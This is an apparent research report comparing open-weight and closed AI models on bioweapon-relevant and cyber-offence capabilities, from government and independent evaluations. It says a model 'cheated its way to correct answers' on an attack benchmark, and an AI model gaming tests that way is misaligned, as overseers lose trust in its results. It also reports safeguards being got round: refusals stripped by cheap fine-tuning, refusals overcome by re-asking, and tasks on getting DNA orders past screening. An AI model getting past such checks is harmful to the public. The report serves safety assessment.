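Meta left tests of malicious fine-tuning on its Code World Model for future work, though it acknowledged that a fuller assessment would include them. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. But the user doesn't need that expertise, because other people regularly fine-tune open-weight models to remove refusals and post the "uncensored" versions online.

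Reflection AI did not use malicious fine-tuning in its biology tests of Beam either, although those tests were otherwise extensive. They included multi-step tasks that required software tools. In one, the model had to plan how to divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory could make and rejoin. GLM-5.2 and two other models succeeded on every attempt, and 11 of the 13 models solved all ten problems at least once. In a harder task, the model tried to get DNA orders past screening software. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 46%, and Beam scored 28%. Nobody ordered or made any DNA, and each task used only ten sequences.

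Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", its term for a model that doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Beam had scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the highest of the 13 models and almost twice the expert score. It could still count as Limited because GLM-5.2 had scored 60.7%. OpenAI's researchers had warned about this kind of purely relative judgement. Reflection AI also cited barriers outside the model, such as the difficulty of laboratory work, but every developer can make the same argument about its next release.

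### Refusals by DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2

Several of the best-known findings about open-weight models and biological weapons concern whether the models refuse harmful requests. In February 2025, Dario Amodei told the ChinaTalk podcast that DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other in Anthropic's tests, because nothing stopped it from producing rare information relevant to bioweapons. He added that he did not think the model was dangerous yet.

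*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) studied a more capable model. According to *Kimi K2.5*, a digest of the paper on the programmers' site dev.to, the researchers found that the model was about as capable as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but refused fewer requests about dangerous materials. One of the testers then removed most of the remaining refusals in about ten hours with less than $500 of computing, which lowered the refusal rate from 100% to 5% and left the model's core abilities intact.

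CAISI tested how GLM-5.2 responds to a private set of sensitive biological questions. The model answered fewer of them than other Chinese models did, but far more than American models, and it gave more detail. Well-known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct.

GLM-5.2 scored 56% on the VCT, answering difficult virology questions correctly more often than experts do. This supplies part of what is missing, and the two results together are more worrying than either alone.

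Other testers found even weaker refusals. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks, which had both peaceful and harmful uses. Reflection AI tested 13 models on 398 high-risk requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse from ordinary users. Muse Glimmer refused 77% of them, Beam 65% and gpt-oss 61%. None of the other ten models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, refused more than 36%.

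### Trials with people

UK AISI had people without a scientific background write protocols for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). With that odds ratio, a 10% success rate with the internet alone would correspond to about 34% with a model, and a 2% rate to about 9%.

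This effect is much clearer than the one Meta found for Llama 3.1. The tasks differed, so better models may not fully explain the difference. UK AISI doesn't name the models, but its report covers those released up to October 2025. Open-weight models have since caught up with the closed models of that time on general benchmarks, so people can probably now download a model that gives similar help with writing protocols.

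Evidence from laboratory work is more limited. UK AISI says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rate for people without a model, and the more frequent users may have done better because they were more motivated.

Reflection AI ran a small trial comparing two open-weight models, Beam and Kimi K3. It recruited 20 people with no background in science or technology and assigned ten to each model. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using only their assigned model. A specialist graded the plans against 14 criteria.

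Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten with Beam. The average was 6.6 for Kimi K3 and 0.4 for Beam, but most of that difference came from one person who scored 56 with Kimi K3. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1.1.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial can't support that conclusion because no group used the internet without a model. The trial was also too small to show how often a novice might do as well as the person who scored 56. With one such result in ten, the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to over 40%. This rate matters because the danger comes from the few people who get furthest, and an average or median score can obscure their results.

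The participants also used models with their refusals in place. Beam had refused many more of SecureBio's high-risk requests than Kimi K3 had, which may partly explain Beam's lower score. A trial meant to show what an attacker could do would use versions without refusals.

### Removing biology from the training data

A model can know much less about biology than its general level suggests if its developer leaves hazardous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge but did as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted relearning it when fine-tuned on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text.

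The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in their prompt, for instance after a search tool found it. An attacker who can find the right papers can therefore give them to the model. UK AISI calls the early evidence for filtering promising but says it remains unclear how targeted and effective the method can be in practice.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that mild filtering achieves little. OpenAI removed some hazardous text and roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general scores whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After the researchers removed both models' refusals, the models performed about equally well in biology. Many facts appear more than once in a large collection, so half of it probably still contains most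 of them.

Models can also have uneven knowledge without such a filter. Reflection AI says it has yet to filter Beam's data for particular kinds of harm. Beam led the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test but scored only 62% on WMDP-Chem, a multiple-choice test of weapons-relevant chemistry. GLM-5.3 scored 78%, and Llama 4 Maverick had already scored 76% in Meta's assessment. The two companies ran the test differently, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but they don't show the steady improvement seen in virology. Chemistry also has far fewer published tests, and multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model would help someone make or handle a toxic substance.

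### Estimating the lag in biology

Government institutes have published estimates of how many months open-weight models trail closed models in general capability and in cyber, but their reports on leading open-weight models give no such estimate for biology. CAISI reported an overall lag and a cyber lag for GLM-5.2, but in biology it tested only the model's safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI focused their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on cyber. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cyber.

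The institutes have not explained this, but two reasons seem likely. Calculating a lag requires scores on the same test for many models with known release dates. UK AISI has tested many models in biology, but it withholds their names and keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse. Success in hacking is also clear, because the model either gets into the computer or does not. The nearest equivalent in biology is a laboratory trial with people, which nobody can repeat for every new model.

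Refusals can also lower closed models' scores, which makes the lag look shorter. To avoid this, a tester needs a version without refusals, which only the developer can provide. OpenAI developed both gpt-oss and o3, so it could compare gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse. Outside researchers have also tended to leave open-weight models out of the most demanding studies. Huxiu's translation of the CNAS report notes that the strictest studies of AI and biological weapons have excluded Chinese models, and that a February 2026 test of AI agents in biology covered only models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

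The available comparisons suggest a lag of a few months. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, less than four months before gpt-oss, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss roughly matched it on SecureBio's tests. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's tests, so the lag between them is probably longer than four months. The Next Web reported that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. Both findings roughly fit the lag of four to eight months that other testers have measured for general capability.

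General capability is still an unreliable guide to any one model's biological capabilities. Kimi K3 scores nearly six points higher than Kimi K2.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about five months of progress at the frontier, but the two models have the same VCT score. Kimi K3 leads the open-weight models on Reflection AI's other two knowledge tests, though, which cover molecular biology and advanced research problems. A general index may be better at predicting how well a model reasons about biology than how much practical virology it has learned. The index could be badly wrong for a model whose developer has thoroughly filtered its training data.

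With a lag of several months, open models without such filtering may already have reached the level OpenAI treats as High in biology. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed model, as High in July 2025. GPT-5 came out a month later, and by April 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.6 had overtaken GPT-5 in general capability. If biological capability roughly kept pace, people have been able to download models at that level since about the spring of 2026. No published uplift trial has tested whether those models, with their refusals removed, would help a novice make a biological weapon.

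## Cyber skills: the lag in government and independent tests

Testers have measured the lag more thoroughly for hacking than for any other dangerous capability, and most of their 2026 estimates fall between four and seven months. UK AISI, CAISI and several independent groups have given open-weight and closed models the same tasks.

To take over a company's systems, an attacker needs to find a vulnerability (a flaw in software that lets someone misuse it) and write an exploit (the code or input that takes advantage of the flaw). The attacker then has to move through the network from the first machine to the one that holds the valuable data. Most of the tests concentrate on writing exploits and moving through a network.

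### UK AISI's short tasks

In July 2026, UK AISI published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skills. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, each a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when released.

The first test consisted of 70 short tasks in four levels of difficulty:

| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
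| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The tasks include breaking into web applications, defeating weak cryptography, and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and UK AISI compared average success rates.

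GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at all four levels. Both closed models came out on 5 February 2026 and GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so the lag was a little over four months. The match is least certain at the expert level, which has only eight tasks, so one extra solution can move a score by 12.5 points.

UK AISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 465*, placed V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. If catching up means at least equaling a closed model, Clark's placement would mean V4 Pro had caught up with GPT-5 but not Opus 4.5, a lag of eight and a half months.

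These results did not depend on the small token budget. When UK AISI ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones.

UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It did not publish the scores or name the models, so outsiders can't tell how steadily the lag shrank or whether one unusually good model accounts for the change.

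### "The Last Ones"

UK AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that experts have filled with vulnerable machines. In one range, "The Last Ones", the model has to steal data from a protected internal database. The network has about 20 machines in four separate sections, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

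The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords or other credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer software. The model works through a simple harness with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with standard hacking tools. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, far more than a model can process at once, so the harness condenses earlier parts of the run.

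GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11.

On the cyber range, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had itself been behind the cyber frontier. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, longer than the four to seven months that UK AISI gives as its headline result. That result fits GLM-5.2 much better.

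UK AISI has only a few ranges, so it considers the range results weaker evidence than the short-task results. The range results are also harder to interpret because each step depends on earlier ones. A model that can't do step 12 gets no credit even if it could do steps 13 to 32, so one missing skill can look like a general weakness. UK AISI says it can't tell whether a model that stalls lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

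### The cost of an attempt

The open-weight models were cheaper to run than the older closed models they matched. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. UK AISI used other hosting for the open-weight models, so its costs may have differed.

It also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The difference was much larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at $0.28.

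Low prices help an attacker most when a model succeeds occasionally, because the attacker can keep trying. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5. The extra runs don't help if they all stall at the same step.

### CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2

CAISI's November 2025 test of Kimi K2 Thinking gives some idea of where open-weight models stood before the improvements of 2026. The model solved 50.5% of CVE-Bench, compared with 36.7% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 66.7% for Claude Opus 4. On Cybench it scored 40%, the same as DeepSeek V3.1 and below both Opus 4 and the open-weight gpt-oss.

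CAISI did not estimate a lag from these scores. Opus 4 was more than five months old when Kimi K2 Thinking came out and still scored higher on both benchmarks, so the lag was probably longer than that. This is consistent with the 6 to 10 months that UK AISI measured for slightly earlier models.

A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek-R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. The safety record for late 2025 is therefore mostly about other models.

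By July 2026, CAISI had rated GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber, a lag of just over four months. It combined results from several benchmarks using item response theory (IRT), as it does for general capability. UK AISI had already found the two models similar on short tasks using its own private test set, which makes CAISI's rating more believable.

GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, where CAISI's score put it six months behind. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed the opposite pattern in April, when cyber was one of its weakest areas. A model's overall score is a poor guide to its hacking skills, even when the same agency measures both.

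GLM-5.2 was still far behind the strongest closed models of the time:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

CTF-Archive consists of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview is a closed model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026.

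### ExploitBench and Kimi K3

ExploitBench comes from Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In CAISI's version, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can.

The benchmark gives partial credit through 16 flags for each flaw, starting with reaching the faulty code and making it crash. Higher flags require the model to read and write memory at will, or to redirect the program. The top flags require arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run any code the attacker chooses. A model's score is the percentage of all flags it captures.

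Moonshot released Kimi K3 to users in July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested it before the weights came out. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark, so a difference of two or three points between models may mean little.

Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the most cyber-capable models achieved it on an average of 20. Kimi K3's 32% score came entirely from the lower flags, awarded for steps that can help an attacker crash a program or read its memory but do not give control of it. Its true success rate at code execution could still be above zero, since a model that succeeds 7% of the time would fail all 41 tasks about one time in 20.

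On "The Last Ones", the average Kimi K3 run got as far as step 17. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the American models with the strongest hacking skills averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, so the other nine must have averaged about step 15. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the attack, the best of them in six or seven runs out of ten.

One success in ten runs could be enough for a patient attacker. If the true success rate is 10% and the runs are independent, 22 runs give a 90% chance of at least one complete attack. The true rate is very uncertain, though, because ten runs are too few to distinguish a model that succeeds 2% of the time from one that succeeds 30% of the time.

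The institutes placed Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 and significantly below the latest closed models, but did not estimate its lag in months. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests.

GLM-5.3 soon replaced Kimi K3 as the best open-weight model at hacking. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Anthropic researchers confirmed in September that the model could build complete exploits by itself (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

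### Epoch AI's Cyber ECI

Epoch AI has also built the Cyber ECI, a version of its capabilities index for hacking. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). The benchmarks include ExploitBench, Cybench, UK AISI's short tasks and "The Last Ones".

Epoch AI has to adjust some of the scores before combining them. ExploitGym, for example, has 898 real flaws, but its creators estimate that only 60 to 70% of them allow arbitrary code execution. Epoch AI therefore treats a score of 65% as 100%.

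In October 2026, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used the index to compare open-weight and closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the main scores:

| Model | Weights | Released | Cyber ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | Announced August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April 2026 | 162 |
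| Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026, to selected organisations | 165 |
| Opus 5.5 | Closed | By October 2026 | 171 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | By October 2026 | 171 |

Epoch AI measured the lag by counting back from October to the closed models with similar scores, whereas UK AISI counts back from the open-weight model's release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, so by UK AISI's method it trailed GPT-5.4 by only five to six months. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

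### Lyptus Research's time horizons

Open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months in cyber tests by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm. Lyptus used METR's method, which measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time. The tests included 291 tasks and involved ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks that take an expert about three hours.

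The length of task that the best models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. An open-weight model that lags by 5.7 months can therefore handle tasks about half as long, or about an hour and a half when the best closed models can handle three hours.

UK AISI estimates faster progress, with task length doubling roughly every four to five months before Mythos Preview. At that pace, a model four months behind the frontier can handle tasks a little over half as long as the frontier's, and a model seven months behind, tasks about a third as long.

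### Irregular's multistage attacks

The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and found that it did best on short technical problems. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the model as strong at reverse engineering, cryptographic reasoning and building exploits.

GLM-5.3 did better on Irregular's longer test, CyScenarioBench, whose attacks have several stages that depend on one another. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular first saw this kind of progress from a closed model with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

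Developers of closed models report CyScenarioBench results as the share of all runs that succeed. Anthropic reported 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios, or 23%, but a scenario counted if the model completed it even once, so its share of successful runs may have been much lower.

### The estimates compared

Where the testers did not give a lag, the table uses release dates to calculate one if possible.

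| Date | Tester | Method | Open-weight model | Closest closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | UK AISI | Internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | Not named | 6 to 10 months |
| November 2025 | CAISI | CVE-Bench and Cybench | Kimi K2 Thinking | Below Opus 4 and GPT-5 | More than 5 months (calculated) |
| Spring 2026 | Lyptus Research | Time horizons on 291 tasks | Leading open models | Leading closed models | 5.7 months |
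| July 2026 | UK AISI | 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | "The Last Ones" | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months (calculated) |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | "The Last Ones" | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | IRT on several cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
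| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | ExploitBench and "The Last Ones" | Kimi K3 | Below the latest models | Not estimated |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Irregular | 13 multistage attacks | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.2 | About 8 months (calculated) |

These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not all independent. The Cyber ECI includes UK AISI's results and two benchmarks that Lyptus Research ran. An error in one group's testing could therefore affect another group's estimate.

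### Long tasks increase the lag

GLM-5.2 trailed frontier closed models by four months on short tasks and by nearly seven on "The Last Ones". DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag also grew, from five months to more than seven. The longest estimate of GLM-5.3's lag comes from Irregular's multistage attacks.

Part of the explanation may be that small differences in reliability add up over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 equally hard steps and one failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 93% of the time will complete the attack about one time in ten, as Kimi K3 did. A model that succeeds 98.4% of the time will complete it six times in ten. On a test of only 70 short tasks, the two models would look almost the same.

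Real runs are more forgiving because a model can often retry a failed step. The steps of "The Last Ones" also vary in difficulty. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, offers a different explanation. He thinks open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones. The published results fit both explanations.

The long tests more closely resemble what an attacker would want an autonomous model to do, so seven months or more is probably the better estimate of the lag for autonomous attacks. The four-month figure is more relevant for a skilled person who uses the model to solve one problem at a time.

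### A jump by closed models takes months to appear in the lag

Closed models improved unusually quickly in April 2026. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on the Cyber ECI, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

As with general capability, a jump like this widens the score gap immediately, but the measured lag grows only as time passes. If a closed model is seven months ahead of the old trend, and open-weight models follow that trend five months behind, they will need twelve months to match the closed model.

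UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months does not reflect the April jump. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before the jump, and UK AISI warned that this result does not predict whether open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly. In October, about six months after those two models appeared, GLM-5.3 came close to both, scoring two points below GPT-5.5 and five below Mythos Preview on the Cyber ECI. By then, the best closed models scored six points above Mythos Preview.

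### The choice of benchmark

A benchmark shows almost no lag once the best models score near its ceiling. On CyberGym, where a model must crash a program using a described flaw, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On the harder ExploitBench, Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, almost 24 points more than GLM-5.3. Epoch AI considers CyberGym scores close to their ceiling, so the ExploitBench comparison is more informative.

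The lag may also be shorter for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models. The security startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This is limited evidence, because recognising a flaw in a chosen piece of code is easier than finding one in a whole program. Still, an attacker might be able to find flaws with a model that could not exploit them.

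### Token budgets and elicitation

UK AISI did little elicitation (work to draw out a model's full ability) on the open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. An attacker could do more, such as building a harness for one specific model or fine-tuning it on hacking problems.

The token budget can change a model's measured time horizon by more than the whole lag between open and closed models. When Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress. A comparison is only fair if both models get a similar budget, as they did in UK AISI's tests.

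An attacker has no reason to keep to the same token budget for both models. The same money buys nearly twice as many tokens from GLM-5.2 as from Opus 4.6. If GLM-5.2 gains as much from extra tokens as GPT-5.3 Codex did, part of its lag would disappear at equal spending.

### Safeguards on the closed models

CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards, such as filters, switched off. UK AISI and CAISI did the same for the American models they compared with Kimi K3. The models' trained refusals remained in place.

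Testing with the filters off is the right way to compare capabilities, but the public gets closed models with the filters on. An attacker who can't get around the filters will find a closed model less useful than its score suggests, so its practical advantage over an open-weight model is smaller than the lag implies.

The open-weight models' safeguards hardly affected these tests. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, such as requests for help with sabotage, but never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused UK AISI's short tasks, usually in reverse engineering, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

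### What the simulated networks lack

When a model attacks "The Last Ones", nobody is monitoring the network, there is no defensive software, and there is no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. The designers also made sure that a route to the database exists, and the model starts with network access, which a real attacker would first have to obtain.

UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3's one complete run shows the model can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks by itself, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The run does not show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

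ExploitBench has a similar limit. The top score requires only running code inside the browser's sandbox, which keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. An attacker would usually need a second exploit to escape the sandbox and take over the whole machine.

It is unclear how active defenders would change the lag. If the stronger closed models are also better at avoiding detection, open-weight models would trail further behind on a defended network. If defenders caught every model within the first few steps, the test would show no lag.

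## GLM-5.3 and autonomous exploit building

In April 2026, Anthropic had a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could build complete exploits without human help, and it judged the model too dangerous for general release. By September, anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which had much of the same ability.

### Mythos Preview's restricted release

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described it in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* as a general-purpose model that was "strikingly capable" at computer security. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by its ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine those into a complete attack, rather than by its ability to find flaws.

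Independent tests supported this. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, and GPT-5.5 on two. No other model tested achieved it on any. Mythos Preview received occasional human hints in that run, but without them its average score fell only from 9.90 to 9.55 out of 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed both of UK AISI's simulated networks, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It solved the second network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

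Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview only through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive work. The programme grew to about 200 vetted organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a sibling model with safeguards, to the public, but kept Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, restricted.

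### What defenders did with the head start

By late May, seven weeks after the announcement, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. These included 271 in an early build of the Firefox browser and one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

It is less clear how many of these vulnerabilities only Mythos Preview could have found. In a June review of the public evidence, Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

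The members' own reports are also mixed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

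Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in building exploits. Its advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious. That can still save defenders a lot of work, because someone has to check every report.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai said the model was so capable that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Only selected security partners had access during that time.

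Z.ai therefore planned to release the weights on 28 August. It seems to have roughly kept to that date, since Nathan Lambert wrote on 6 October that the weights had been out for more than a month.

A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed that no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety as a public reason for delaying an open release. The delay was still a much weaker safeguard than the American approach. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. The companies can keep that rule indefinitely. Z.ai's partners had a two-week head start, while Glasswing's members had more than four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

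### Exploits for known flaws

Anthropic published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article on the blog of the web host Donweb (Blanco, 2026).

That difference is too small to rank the models. If Anthropic repeated the test, chance alone would typically change the difference by about ten exploits, and probably by more, because repeated attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together.

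Absolute success rates depend heavily on the test set-up. Mythos Preview succeeded in only 14% of Anthropic's attempts, but it exploited 21 of the 41 flaws in the test that The Decoder described. Both results can be right if the model usually needed several tries per flaw, or if Anthropic defined a complete exploit more strictly.

Anthropic also tested the models on 100 random tasks from an internal benchmark based on OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches open-source software for bugs. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did.

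Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2 came out, and Kimi K3, from July, had failed to achieve code execution on any ExploitBench flaw. Within one summer, open-weight models went from almost never succeeding at this task to succeeding in about one attempt in eight. An attacker can use a model with that success rate because they can easily check whether an exploit works and try again if it doesn't.

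Z.ai's own ExploitBench result for GLM-5.3, 54.4%, is harder to interpret. According to the model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai combined everything the model achieved on each flaw over three rounds, which can make the score higher than the average for one round but never lower. CAISI had given Mythos Preview 57.2% on the same benchmark, but it is not clear that GLM-5.3 would have come so close under CAISI's rules.

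### Exploits built from published fixes

Developers of open-source software often publish the code for a fix before the updated program reaches users. The patch gap is the time from when developers publish the fix to when users install the update. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that attackers can work backwards from a fix to the flaw it repairs, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update.

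Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could autonomously build exploits for Firefox, which has more than 200 million active users, and published the results on 29 October. In an offline sandbox, the model built working exploits for six recent versions of the browser without human input, at a cost of about $1,000 each. It worked from fixes that had not yet reached users. Each exploit was a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 11 November).

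Epoch AI could not repeat the result with Chrome, though it thinks better prompts or a stronger model might succeed. The experiment also covered only part of a real attack, since an attacker would still have to choose targets, get them to visit the page and avoid detection. But Anthropic says writing the exploit used to be the hardest part, because few people had the necessary skills.

Mythos Preview had taken a similar test in June. Given 18 recent Firefox fixes, it built eight exploits that could run code of the attacker's choice. Given 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is private, it built eight more that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

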